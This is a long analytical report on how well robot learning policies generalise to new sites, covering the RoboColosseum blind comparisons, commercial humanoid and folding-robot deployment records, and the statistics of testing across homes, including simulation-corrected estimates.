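In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran blind comparisons outside the laboratory. Over 41 days in September and October 2026, their operators made 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including offices, homes, food courts and factories. The network covers campuses and industrial buildings in Singapore, homes in Malaysia and factories in China.

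The study tested eight systems. Five were vision-language-action models (VLAs), including π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The other three were general AI models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) that looked at camera images and chose one movement at a time. In this part of the study, called the Open Track, the operator made up a feasible task from whatever was at the site, and no system had been trained for that particular task. The VLAs had learned from recordings of the type of robot they controlled, while the general models received no demonstrations.

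No system succeeded more than 13 per cent of the time in any of six task categories, such as picking and placing, opening and closing, or handling cloth. Operators also rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10. The success rate was 30.7 per cent on tasks rated 1 to 4 and 0.4 per cent on tasks rated 9 or 10. Average progress fell from 56.6 to 3.5 per cent between these two groups, so robots usually failed near the beginning of the hardest tasks.

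These rates are far below the 90 per cent that Etukuru and colleagues reported, but the robots had a much harder job. Each of the five earlier policies performed a single action, learned from roughly 500 to 1,200 demonstrations, whereas the operator in the Open Track could ask for anything that seemed feasible.

The general models did surprisingly well against the VLAs, making more progress in 394 of 901 comparisons. The VLAs made more progress in 265, and the rest were ties. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were ahead by 11 to 12 percentage points on average, while Grok 4.7 was behind by 7.5. What the VLAs had learned from robot recordings did not give them an overall advantage at these sites.

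To rank the systems, Nguyen and colleagues give each system an ability θ and each task a difficulty β. They assume that the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. They first estimate the difficulty from the operator's rating, then adjust it using the results, so that a task counts as harder if both systems fail. This keeps a system from dropping in the ranking just because it was given harder tasks.

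### Policies trained at the test site

The other part of the study, the Fine-tune Track, is similar to what happens when a company keeps training its policy at the customer's site. For each of 20 tasks, operators recorded 100 demonstrations at the test site, using the same robot. The researchers fine-tuned all five VLAs on these demonstrations and gave each 25 trials per task.

| Robot | Where the tests took place | Best policy's success rate | Average of the five policies |
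|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a low-cost arm | Mostly campus spaces in Singapore | 82.4% (GR00T N1.7) | 59.2% |
| Franka, a research arm | One office in Shenzhen | 84.0% (π0.5) | 47.5% |
| Bimanual-YAM, a pair of arms | Campus spaces in Singapore | 93.6% (π0.5) | 53.8% |
| G1, a walking humanoid | Homes in Malaysia | 0% | 0% |

The best results are high, but the averages show that demonstrations collected at the test site don't guarantee success. In the Shenzhen office, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never put a marker in a pen holder. MolmoAct2 put the marker in the holder 22 times but never opened the drawer far enough. A customer who saw only one of these tasks would badly misjudge either policy.

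The humanoid was tested in the same homes where its demonstrations were recorded, so an unfamiliar site can't explain its failures. Its tasks were longer than the others and involved walking, squatting or turning around, for example to load a washing machine. The policies completed 13 to 23 per cent of the steps on average but never finished a whole task. Making the training site more like the customer's home would not be enough for a robot at this stage.

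### Why the gap is not the effect of the site

Unfamiliar places alone may not explain the gap between the Open Track's 13 per cent and the 84 and 93.6 per cent after fine-tuning, because the tasks also differed. The Fine-tune Track had five fixed tasks for each robot, with known objects, while the Open Track had thousands of improvised ones. The fixed tasks have no difficulty ratings on the same scale. If operators would have rated them all as easy, 30.7 per cent would be a fairer starting point than 13. The 84 and 93.6 per cent are also the best results out of five policies.

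Training is the hardest difference to correct for, because a policy learns both the task and the site from 100 demonstrations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy succeeds at a task 20 per cent of the time without any demonstrations of it and 85 per cent of the time with demonstrations from the test site. If demonstrations from another building would have raised that to 70 per cent, learning the site accounts for only 15 of the 65 points gained. If they would have raised it to 30 per cent, learning the site accounts for 55. The published results fit either case, because no policy learned a task at one site and performed it at another. The two tracks also started from different versions of the models.

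### Rankings that change with the site, robot and track

Nguyen and colleagues tested the stability of policy rankings in several ways, with mixed results. If rankings are stable, a company could use its curated site to identify the best policy even if the success rates measured there are wrong.

They first divided the Open Track sites at random into two halves and ranked the systems separately in each. On the Franka and the paired arms, about 85 per cent of pairs of systems ranked in the same order in both halves. On the low-cost SO-101, only 59 per cent did, when chance would give 50. The sites may matter more for that robot, or the systems may be too close in ability for the available trials to separate them. Each half contained many sites, so a ranking from a single site would probably be even less stable.

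The five VLAs also ranked differently in the two tracks. On the Franka, π0.5 was last of the five in the Open Track but first after fine-tuning, while G0.5 fell from second place to last. Across the three robots that appeared in both tracks, 13 of the 30 pairs of policies kept their order, slightly fewer than the 15 expected by chance. With only five policies and so many differences between the tracks, this doesn't show that Open Track results can't predict performance after fine-tuning. But a company that plans to fine-tune at each customer's site should compare policies after fine-tuning, since the best policy before it may not be the best afterwards.

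Rankings agreed poorly between robots as well. Nguyen and colleagues measured the agreement across all four robots in the Fine-tune Track with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. They found 0.24, about the same as the 0.25 that four random rankings would give on average. Much of the disagreement comes from the humanoid, on which every policy failed and the ranking depends on partial progress. For the other three robots, the average correlation between rankings is about 0.27. Each robot had its own tasks and places, so differences between the robots may not be the cause of the disagreement.

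Atreya and colleagues found that about 100 comparisons were enough to rank their seven policies well. For the eight systems in the Open Track, a random subset of the data had to contain about 1,100 comparisons to put 90 per cent of pairs of systems in the same order as the full data did. One possible reason is that most Open Track trials failed, and two failures on the same task reveal little about which system is better. Choosing the most informative pairs to compare next reduced the number needed to between 400 and 500.

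### When evaluators choose the tasks

In both blind studies, the evaluators chose the tasks. This makes them far more varied than a fixed list would be, but the success rate then depends on the evaluators' choices as well as the policies.

Evaluators can raise the measured success rate through the tasks they choose. They soon learn what a robot can do and may avoid tasks they expect it to fail. In the Open Track, evaluators are asked to choose feasible tasks, which excludes much of what a household would want done. Liu and colleagues similarly chose only objects that fit the gripper.

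Evaluators can also lower the success rate by looking for weaknesses. In Atreya and colleagues' study, evaluators asked robots to fit a coffee machine's filter holder into a grinder, and in one case to "do absolutely nothing", and the robot failed that task. Atreya and colleagues consider it an advantage that evaluators can make the tasks harder as policies improve. Harder tasks help to tell good policies apart, but they also mean that success rates could stay the same for years while the policies get much better.

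The Open Track results show how large the effect could be. If 80 per cent of tasks had come from the easiest group and 20 per cent from the hardest, the success rate would have been about 25 per cent (0.8 × 30.7 + 0.2 × 0.4). With the proportions reversed, it would have been about 6 per cent. The same systems could therefore have a success rate about four times as high just because operators chose easier tasks.

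Difficulty ratings only partly solve this problem because operators recorded them together with the results. A task may seem harder after two robots have failed at it, which would exaggerate the gap between 30.7 and 0.4 per cent.

Blind pairing protects rankings better than it protects success rates, because both policies get the same task. But the choice of tasks can still favour one kind of policy. Atreya and colleagues found that some policies were better at following precise instructions and others at smooth movements such as wiping. If evaluators had chosen more wiping tasks, the ranking might have been different.

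A company could avoid most of these problems by asking a random sample of customers, before they see the robot, to list the jobs they want done in a week, and then drawing test tasks from those lists. Jobs the robot can't attempt should stay in the sample and count as failures.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures how much performance changes when a policy moves from a curated site to ordinary ones. To measure that, researchers would train a policy at a curated site, then test it without further training on the same tasks at that site and at randomly chosen real sites. The test of π0.5 in mock rooms and three real homes came close to this design, but it included too few homes, and nobody reported choosing them at random.

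The researchers could run two sets of trials in each home. In the first, the robot would use cups, drawers and cloths brought from the curated site, so any drop in success would come from the room's light, surfaces, heights and clutter. In the second, it would use the household's own things, and any further drop would come from the objects. The same staff should set up both kinds of site, follow the same rule about when to reset the scene, and avoid tidying first. Testing at least two policies would also show whether their ranking at the curated site holds in the homes.

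Nguyen and colleagues already have most of what a first version of this test needs, including operators at many sites, robots on trolleys and the recorded demonstrations. After fine-tuning, π0.5 swept tissues into a dustpan in all 25 trials on a terrace at a Singapore university. An operator could take the same robot, brush and dustpan to 50 of the other sites and repeat the task without retraining. The sites are not a random sample, but the results would show whether the policy had learned the task or only how to do it on that terrace. If it succeeded nearly everywhere, demonstrations from one terrace would be enough to teach this task. If it mostly failed, the researchers could then record the same number of demonstrations spread across several sites and repeat the test.

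## What deployed robots show

A robot at a customer's site runs for far longer than the trials described so far did, and it has to cope with worn parts, late deliveries and busy staff. A full log of that work could help supply the comparison missing from the previous section. It would list every job the robot attempted, every site running the same policy, and every intervention, meaning any time a person took over, reset the scene or rescued the robot. Most public records give the amount of work done but leave out the interventions.

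### What robots do for paying customers

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) graded 14 tasks by how close robots were to doing them commercially without human control. Of the 11 tasks that involve handling objects, only warehouse picking, in which a robot picks varied items and moves them to a container or conveyor, had reached full commercial use. Robots could sort parcels, fold laundry and tidy a bedroom fairly reliably, but mostly in controlled settings. The other seven tasks, including cleaning a kitchen and taking out the rubbish, were further from use.

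Based on interviews with roboticists, the survey puts the reliability of warehouse picking at over 99 per cent, and possibly 99.9 per cent. The difference matters a lot to a warehouse. A hypothetical arm making 500 picks an hour would fail five times an hour at 99 per cent and once every two hours at 99.9 per cent.

Both of the survey's main examples also need some human help. Amazon's Vulcan arm, which moves goods in and out of storage shelves, calls for a person when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from containers by itself, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first.

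Rivière and Denain found that companies rarely show a robot working in a new place without further training. Laundry and tidying are the exceptions. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and a robot from the company DYNA folded clothes in an office lobby, a car park and an exhibition hall. For tidying, the main evidence is π0.5's performance in homes that were not in its training data. The companies chose all these places, so the demonstrations show that transfer is possible but not how often it works.

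DYNA's commercial work is narrower than its demonstrations. At Monster Laundry, its robot folded more than 200,000 towels in three months, and 99 per cent passed the quality check. The towels belonged to ten commercial clients but seem to have gone through one laundry, so the result is more evidence of endurance than of how the robot performs in new places. In a separate 24-hour run, the robot folded over 850 napkins with 99.4 per cent success and no interventions. About five napkins must therefore have been folded badly. Because a run without interventions can still include failures, a buyer needs to know how many of each there were.

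### Humanoids in factories and warehouses

Shipment figures are a poor guide to how many humanoids do useful work. The market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 (Sellers, 2026, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*). About 30 per cent went into real-world work, up from 16 per cent in 2025, and the rest went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres. *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (TechNode, 2026) gives a lower total of about 19,100 but a higher industrial and commercial share of over 70 per cent. The two counts may classify buyers differently, since a firm that buys robots to record training data is a commercial customer even if its robots never do a commercial job.

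One of the better documented trials took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to Assembly Magazine (2025), two Figure 02 humanoids took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture for welding during an 11-month pilot. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of running time and 90,000 parts loaded. The requirements and targets were to complete each cycle of three parts in 84 seconds, load the parts correctly in more than 99 per cent of cycles and need no interventions during a shift. Figure doesn't say how often the robots met them.

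At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, or roughly one every 150 seconds of running time. The robots may still have met the 84-second requirement, because the running time may include testing and waiting for the welding line. The other two targets are also hard to meet together. A ten-hour shift has room for about 430 cycles of 84 seconds, so even at 99 per cent accuracy, the robot would have to correct about four bad cycles without help.

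Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW* reports that BMW later used the newer Figure 03 for a different job, arranging parts in the order the assembly line needs them. BMW's continued use of the robots is some evidence in their favour, but it doesn't show that the original policy transfers, because both the robot and the job had changed. In August 2026, a BMW logistics manager said of the company's humanoids that "they're still slower than humans" (quoted in Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, 2026).

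Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, which mostly carries plastic storage boxes called totes, has worked at more places. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, cites more than 65,000 operating hours across nine customer sites. An earlier article in The Robot Report gives the same hours but refers to "commitments across nine customer facilities", which might include sites where no robot had yet started. Digit has moved over 100,000 totes at logistics firm GXO's warehouse in Georgia. It has also moved about 25,000 at parts maker Schaeffler's plants, with roughly 98 per cent "operational accuracy", according to Agility's stock market filing. If that figure is the share of totes moved correctly, about 500 went wrong. We don't know whether the robot, a worker or a remote operator dealt with those.

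Chinese makers report similar figures for single workstations. The sewing technology company Aitu claims 97 per cent success at separating pieces of fabric, for one product category and one type of cloth, according to *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (People's Daily Online, 2026). In the same article, PIABOT Robotics says its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks at an electronics manufacturer in eight hours without an error. If the attempts were independent, the error rate in those conditions was probably below 0.13 per cent (3 / 2,283). A different type of component or a dustier hall could change that rate greatly. The article notes that a robot trained on one material may struggle with another.

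The table collects what these records disclose, along with a cleaning robot discussed below.

| Robot and job | Reported by | Period | Sites | Success | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA, folding towels | Maker | 3 months | Apparently one laundry | 99% accepted | Not stated |
| DYNA, folding napkins | Maker | 24 hours | One | 99.4% | None |
| Figure 02, loading metal parts | Maker | 11 months | One | Target above 99% | Target of none |
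| Digit, moving totes at Schaeffler | Maker | Not stated | Number not stated | About 98% | Not stated |
| G2, electronics work | Maker | 8 hours | One | No errors in 2,283 tasks | Not stated |
| Aitu, separating fabric | Maker | Not stated | Number not stated | 97% on one fabric | Not stated |
| Loki, cleaning buildings | Maker | Over 6 months | Campuses and offices, number not stated | Not stated | "Many edge cases" |

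Only one of these records gives the number of interventions, and it covers one day. None reports separate success rates for a policy's first site and its later ones, so even 65,000 hours of work can't show how much performance changes from one site to another.

### A packing line at Siemens

A company's own researchers gave a more candid account in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt, Meister and colleagues, 2026). It describes an attempt to use π0.5 at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. Two robot arms had to pick a transparent bag holding a manual and a cable from a pile of similar bags and tuck it into the space left in a cardboard box. Nothing could stick up above the product, because the box had to close flat.

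The researchers started in a mock robot cell at a Siemens laboratory, where they recorded around 900 demonstrations. A worker would shake the bag to settle its contents, then curl it to fit the space. Operators steering the robot could not do either movement consistently, and repeated shaking is difficult for a policy that has no memory of what it just did. The researchers therefore changed the method so that one arm lifts the bag, letting gravity settle the contents, and the other pushes in anything that sticks out. Although the mock cell could not provide a success rate for the factory, it exposed movements that the robot would struggle with anywhere.

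They then spent about two weeks on the factory floor and recorded another 2,535 demonstrations, roughly ten hours of data. At first they used small piles of bags with settled contents, placed where the gripper could easily reach them. They lifted one restriction at a time, each only after the current policy had succeeded in at least 70 per cent of test attempts. The last main round, with 1,401 demonstrations, used full piles of jumbled bags, as in production.

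The success rate after all this "did not meet expectations". The study doesn't give the figure, but its breakdown of failures allows an estimate. In the last trial, some types of error each occurred in 7.7 per cent of failed attempts and another in 23 per cent. These are one thirteenth and three thirteenths, so there must have been at least 13 failures. The trial started with 30 bags, so the policy probably succeeded with no more than 17 of them, or 57 per cent. Across the two unrestricted trials, the most common error was leaving part of the bag's contents on top of the product, which happened in 65 per cent of failures. The robot picked up more than one bag in 23 per cent of failures.

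The policy had learned from thousands of demonstrations in the same cell with the same kind of bag, so an unfamiliar site can't explain this result. Like the humanoid that failed in the homes where it was trained, the robot had trouble with the task itself. Zhu and colleagues attribute many failures to cameras with a poor view of the bag. They also suspect a problem with the demonstrations of how to recover from mistakes. Operators recorded these by steering the robot into failed positions on purpose, but the policy may fail in other ways when it runs by itself. They suggest letting the policy run and having a person take over when it goes wrong, which would supply the situations missing from ordinary demonstrations, as described in the theory section.

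### π0 outside its makers' laboratory

Outside researchers can also test a policy before anybody sells it. In *Evaluating π₀ in the Wild*, Wang, Leonard, Daniilidis and colleagues (2025) ran more than 300 trials of Physical Intelligence's π0 at the University of Pennsylvania. They used a version trained further on the DROID dataset, which was collected on the same type of robot arm, and did not tune it to their room. The tests took place in the laboratory's mock kitchen, so they show how a policy performs when it moves from its makers' sites to another group's curated site, and a customer's home could be harder.

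The researchers made up tasks as they went along, moved the cameras and looked for difficult cases. On average, the robot got 42.3 per cent of the way through a task. It completed 24 per cent of pick-and-place tasks and 28.5 per cent of tasks involving doors, drawers and lids. It did better at closing a cabinet (62.5 per cent progress) than at opening one (14 per cent), and made almost no progress with coffee machines.

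Some failures can be traced to the training data. When told to open a drawer, the robot sometimes took hold of the handle and stopped. The researchers attribute this to the recordings, in which an arm holding a handle is usually motionless, making stillness the most likely next movement. When they typed nonsense instead of an instruction, the robot picked up marker pens, which make up about a sixth of the objects in DROID. The wording of instructions also mattered. The robot always failed to close a toy toilet when told to "close the toilet", but always succeeded when told to "close the white lid of the toilet".

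The researchers acknowledge that these percentages depend heavily on which tasks interested them, and the robot's gripper could not perform some of the tasks. The policy is also several versions old. But newer systems had even lower success rates on RoboColosseum's improvised tasks, so robots still have difficulty doing whatever someone asks in an unprepared place.

### Homes and offices

Robots sold for the home have provided less evidence. The best known is NEO, a humanoid from 1X. In *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, Mielnik (2026) reported in July that it should reach American homes at the end of the year, for $20,000 or $499 a month, and that operators would steer it at first. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) was impressed by its new hands but thought it still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. In October,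 Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры* (2026) described NEO as already on sale but controlled by a person in a virtual reality headset. It is unclear how many customers have one and what share of the chores it does by itself.

Promotional videos don't establish when robot policies work in messy real settings. For *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), Token Runner checked ten videos from robot makers for a statement that the robot was acting on its own. Three videos, all from Figure, included one. One was partly labelled, five gave no indication either way, and Token Runner could not check the last.

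Sunday Robotics, another household robot company, has tried to make its robots work in unfamiliar homes. Its research director, Alper Canberk, told the Florida television station WFTV that many robots seem capable in places they have seen before but struggle in a home with a different layout. His team used three-dimensional scans of more than 500 homes to train a model that uses a map of the home as it works. He said the model helped the robot with tasks in new homes that involved both moving around and handling objects, but he gave no success rate.

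Cleaning robots for commercial buildings have worked longer. Loki Robotics says its one-armed, wheeled robots ran eight-hour shifts at campuses and offices for over six months. Rivière and Denain found little public data on their performance. One robot carried a rubbish bag out of a building by lift, at about a tenth of human speed, but could not close the bag.

### Why deployment records flatter

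Robot suppliers tend to start with customers who suit them. Agility charges about $500,000 for a trial of Digit, according to Sellers, so trial customers need a large budget and probably have a job in mind that the robot can do. Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, found that $1.1 million of the company's $1.8 million in 2025 sales came from parties connected to it, mostly one unnamed investor who bought five robots. The customer behind its largest order, for 1,000 robots, will receive rights to buy Agility shares as the robots go into service. Customers who gain when the supplier succeeds have a reason to be more patient than later customers may be, though none of this shows that Digit works badly or that these sites are easy. The pattern resembles Opower's, where the most eager electric utilities joined first and saved the most.

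Customers also alter the site to suit the robot. At Erlangen, Siemens added light panels to keep the lighting constant and fixtures to hold the bin and the box in place. Amazon's Vulcan works in an area closed to people. These changes are sensible, and a factory that buys a robot can usually make them too. The robot's results depend on both the policy and the altered site, so a supplier who quotes them should list the alterations. A family might accept a new lamp, but it won't fix household objects in place or keep children out of the kitchen.

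Remote operators can hide a policy's failures from the customer. Loki acknowledges that many unusual situations during its six months of shifts required teleoperation. Suppose a policy completes 90 per cent of jobs alone and an operator completes nine tenths of the rest. The customer sees 99 per cent success (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.9). If the policy's own rate falls to 70 per cent at a harder site and the operator still completes nine tenths of the rest, the customer sees 97 per cent.

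The supplier pays more in wages at the harder site. If each robot attempts 12 jobs an hour and each rescue takes five minutes, a robot at the first site needs about six minutes of an operator's time per hour, so one person can look after at most ten robots. At the harder site it needs 18 minutes, so one person can look after only three. Operator minutes per robot-hour are therefore a better measure of how well a policy transfers than the success rate customers see, and suppliers could publish this figure without revealing how the policy works.

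### Why the records may understate ability

Some failures at work come from the hardware rather than the policy. The forearm was the most common point of hardware failure on Figure's robots at BMW, because it had to fit joints, cables and electronics into a small, hot space. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model. If a broken wrist stops the robot, it completes less work, even though the policy may have chosen the right movement. Customers still have to count these stoppages, but engineers testing whether a policy transfers should record them separately.

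Robots may also work more slowly than they could. Safety standards limit how fast or forcefully an arm may move near people, and Rivière and Denain note that regulations make the true speed of delivery drones hard to judge. At Erlangen, an attempt had to finish within one minute, so a policy that would have packed the bag in 70 seconds counted as a failure. Low speed matters less where nobody is waiting. A household robot that folds the washing while its owner is out can take five times as long as a person and still be useful. Not all robots are slow. PIABOT says its G2 cut one drilling job from about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9.

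Deployment records are also narrow and soon out of date. A factory buys a robot for one job, so its log covers only that job, and the robot may be running a policy that its maker has since improved. Laboratory progress surprised the creator of the Robot Olympics, a set of difficult household challenges for robots. He told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots with cameras and simple grippers could do. Physical Intelligence completed many of the challenges within months, using less than nine hours of task-specific recordings for most of them. Its average success rate was about 52 per cent, so the results show that a robot can do such tasks, but not whether it can do them reliably.

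### Robotaxis

Robotaxis have the longest public record of a partly learned system moving from one mapped area to another. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a fully driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other American cities. In a new city, staff first drive the cars by hand to map lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. The software then drives with a trained specialist at the wheel, while engineers compare its performance with earlier cities' results and look for local difficulties, such as unusual junctions or heavy snow. Employees usually ride without a specialist before the public does, and the service area starts small. Remote staff can advise a car that is stuck, so this record may include hidden human help too. But California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report collisions and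 how often the person at the wheel had to take over, and makers of household robots publish nothing comparable. Waymo treats success in one city as a reason to begin testing in the next, which is more cautious than China's principle of "validate one, deploy a batch".

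## How generalization is checked before release

A company about to release its first household robot must rely on tests because it has no earlier deployments to learn from, whereas Waymo can compare a new city with earlier ones. How much a test proves depends on the number of trials, where they took place and how the company chose those places.

### What a count of successes proves

Suppose a policy makes breakfast in a mock kitchen 20 times out of 20. A policy with a true success rate of 90 per cent would do this about one time in eight (0.9^20 = 0.12), so the perfect score is weak evidence that the true rate is above 90 per cent.

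Testers usually express this uncertainty as a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true rate in at least 95 per cent of tests. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* explains the Clopper-Pearson method, which calculates the range directly from the binomial distribution. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the lower bound is 83.2 per cent. Testers who need only a lower bound can put the whole 5 per cent risk of error on that side, which raises the bound to 86.1 per cent.

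The range of true success rates consistent with a test score narrows slowly as trials are added. By NVIDIA's calculation, a 90 per cent score in 70 trials is compatible with true rates from 80.5 to 95.9 per cent. After 1,030 trials, the range is 88.0 to 91.8 per cent. Telling a policy with a 60 per cent success rate from one with a 70 per cent rate takes about 356 trials of each, assuming the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

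These figures assume that the company reports every test. If the true success rate is 90 per cent and engineers run five batches of 20 tests, they have a 48 per cent chance of getting at least one perfect batch to show customers.

They also assume that the trials are independent, like coin tosses. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran two shirt-folding policies 25 times each, five times from each of five starting arrangements. The policies succeeded 18 and 20 times, and all 12 failures came from the same two arrangements. If the trials had used only the other three arrangements, both policies would have scored 100 per cent, and more trials from those three would probably have changed little.

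### More trials or more homes

Homes can have the same effect as these starting arrangements. If one kitchen has a microwave that the robot can't open, ten attempts there will all fail for the same reason. Statisticians measure this with the within-home correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the policy has the same success rate in every home, and 1 if it always succeeds in some homes and always fails in the others.

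With m trials in each home, the trials are worth less than independent ones by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose ρ is 0.3 and a policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time on average. Success rates in individual homes then have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. With ten trials in each of 20 homes, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 200 trials give about as much information as 54 independent ones. The table shows the effect of spreading the company's 200 trials differently.

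| Homes | Trials in each | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 40 | 5 | 2.2 | 91 |
| 20 | 10 | 3.7 | 54 |
| 5 | 40 | 12.7 | 16 |

Even unlimited trials in the same 20 homes would be worth no more than about 67 independent ones (20 / 0.3).

The true correlation for household robots could be higher or lower than 0.3. The Tsinghua researchers' pouring results from eight new places imply a correlation of about 0.15, although eight places are too few for a reliable estimate. At that value, ten trials in each of 20 homes would provide about as much information as 85 independent trials.

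Moving the robot takes time, so one trial per home is not always the best plan. If setting up in a new home takes as long as 20 trials, and the correlation between outcomes in the same home (ρ) is 0.3, the company gets the most precise estimate for the time it spends by running about seven trials per home (the square root of 20 × 0.7 / 0.3).

If testers run all 200 trials in one mock home, they get a quite precise estimate of the success rate in that home but learn nothing about how the rate varies between homes. They can't estimate ρ without a second home to compare. They also can't treat the mock home as a random draw from customers' homes, because the company designed it.

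### What 59 homes can show

Buyers may care less about the average than about whether the robot will work in their own home, so the company can score each home as pass or fail. If n homes drawn at random all pass, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence that at least a share p of all homes would pass, provided that p^n is no more than 0.05. For a share of 95 per cent, this takes 59 homes, since 0.95^59 = 0.048. It takes 29 homes for 90 per cent and 299 for 99 per cent. If one home fails, a share of 95 per cent takes 93 homes instead of 59.

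Random selection matters as much as the number of homes tested, and every home in the target settings must have the same chance of being chosen. Suppose the company approaches 100 randomly chosen households, 41 refuse and the other 59 pass. The claim then covers only households that would agree to a test, and people in small, crowded flats may be more likely to refuse. Choosing 59 enthusiasts from a waiting list would repeat the site selection bias of Opower's early trials. If the 59 homes are mock-ups, the calculation doesn't apply to customers' homes.

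The claim also depends on what counts as a pass. If a home passes when the robot succeeds in at least nine of ten attempts, a home where the robot's true success rate is 80 per cent will still pass 38 per cent of the time. So 59 passes show that most homes would pass this test, but not that the robot succeeds nine times in ten in most homes.

### What counts as a success

Kress-Gazit and colleagues report that three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate over the table, then put the cup down and tip it over. Two called this a failure and one called it a success. The researchers recommend writing detailed criteria before the test and having someone other than whoever wrote them apply them, which exposes gaps in the wording. They also advise against letting the people who recorded the demonstrations run the test, because those people know how to set up the scene so the robot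 does well.

Even a clear criterion can miss a mistake that a customer would object to. In one of NVIDIA's simulated tests, a robot told to put all the plastic bottles in a bin did so but also put an orange in, and the trial still met the criterion.

Records of each step help engineers decide what to fix. One pancake policy tested by Kress-Gazit and colleagues finished the job in only four of 23 trials, but it flipped the pancake every time, and nearly all its failures came when it tried to pick the pancake up afterwards. In another test, one policy put an energy bar on a tray in 13 of 20 trials and a second did so in 14. In six of its seven failures, the first policy failed to grasp the bar or dropped it too early. The second picked the bar up every time, and in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar in the wrong place. Success rates alone would not show that the first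 policy would be much more dangerous if it were handling a glass.

### Replacing some physical trials with simulated ones

Simulated trials are cheap, but a simulator can be wrong by 30 percentage points, so a company can't simply add them to its physical trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method called SureSim that uses the physical trials to correct the simulated ones. It works as follows:

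1. The testers draw a large number of situations at random from the target settings.
2. They build a simulated copy of each situation and run the policy in all the copies.
3. They choose a small number of the situations at random and run the policy there physically too.
4. For each situation in this small group, they subtract the simulated score from the physical one. The average difference estimates the simulator's error.
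5. They add this average difference to the average simulated score for all the situations.

With n physical trials and N further situations tested only in simulation, the estimate is

(1 / (n + N)) × Σ simulated scores + (1 / n) × Σ (physical score − simulated score)

The first sum covers all n + N situations, and the second covers only the n with physical trials. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy averages 70 per cent in 760 simulated situations. In the 60 situations with physical trials, it averages 68 per cent in simulation and 55 per cent on the robot. The correction is −13 points, so the estimate is 57 per cent. If the simulator overestimates performance by the same amount in every situation, the correction removes the error.

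SureSim also calculates a confidence interval that remains valid with few trials as long as scores stay within known limits, such as 0 and 1. The interval is narrower than one from physical trials alone only if the differences between physical and simulated scores vary less than the physical scores do. If both sets of scores are equally spread out, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between them.

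Badithela and colleagues first tried this with a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate from 200 demonstrations. They tested how well it handled other objects, with 60 in physical trials and up to 700 more in simulation. They tried each object in five starting positions and averaged the results into one score, so they counted 60 independent results instead of 300. The correlation between physical and simulated scores was 0.72. SureSim reduced the width of the interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. It needed over 25 per cent fewer physical trials than a tester would need to get an interval that narrow from physical trials alone.

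With a version of π0 trained further on seven objects, the correlation was 0.59 and SureSim reduced the number of physical trials needed by over 20 per cent. The researchers then left out the hardest of the four starting positions. The robot did well with most objects from the other three, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. The correlation fell to about −0.05, and SureSim did no better than physical trials alone. So a company can't assume that a correlation measured under one set of conditions will hold under another.

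Adding simulations eventually stops helping. Badithela and colleagues simulated up to 50,000 further trials by reusing their objects, but the interval stopped narrowing within the first 5,000. The remaining width came from uncertainty about the correction, which only more physical trials or a better simulator could reduce.

The hardest assumption to meet is the first step's random draw from the target settings. Nobody has a list of all the objects in the world's kitchens, so the researchers treated about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, as representative of the full range. They took the extra simulated objects from a separate collection, leaving out any that didn't resemble something among the 120. The robot stayed at one table throughout. The interval therefore describes how the policy handles objects like these at that table. A company that wanted an interval for homes would have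 to draw homes at random, copy each one in simulation and take the robot to some of them, though SureSim might reduce the number of visits by a quarter.

### Searching for failures

A robot can have a good average success rate and still fail nearly every time under a particular combination of conditions, and a random sample of tests may contain few examples of that combination. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) looks for such combinations in simulation by varying eight features of a pick-and-place job, including the object's weight, size and shape, how slippery it is and how many obstacles surround it.

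The first stage spread 20,000 trials evenly over the possible feature values, half with a Franka arm and half with a UR5e arm. The UR5e trials varied only five of the features. The second stage ran 10,000 more trials with the Franka under conditions where its success rate was between 30 and 70 per cent. These trials are the most informative because a small change in conditions there often turns success into failure. The 30,000 trials took less than 14 hours on one workstation.

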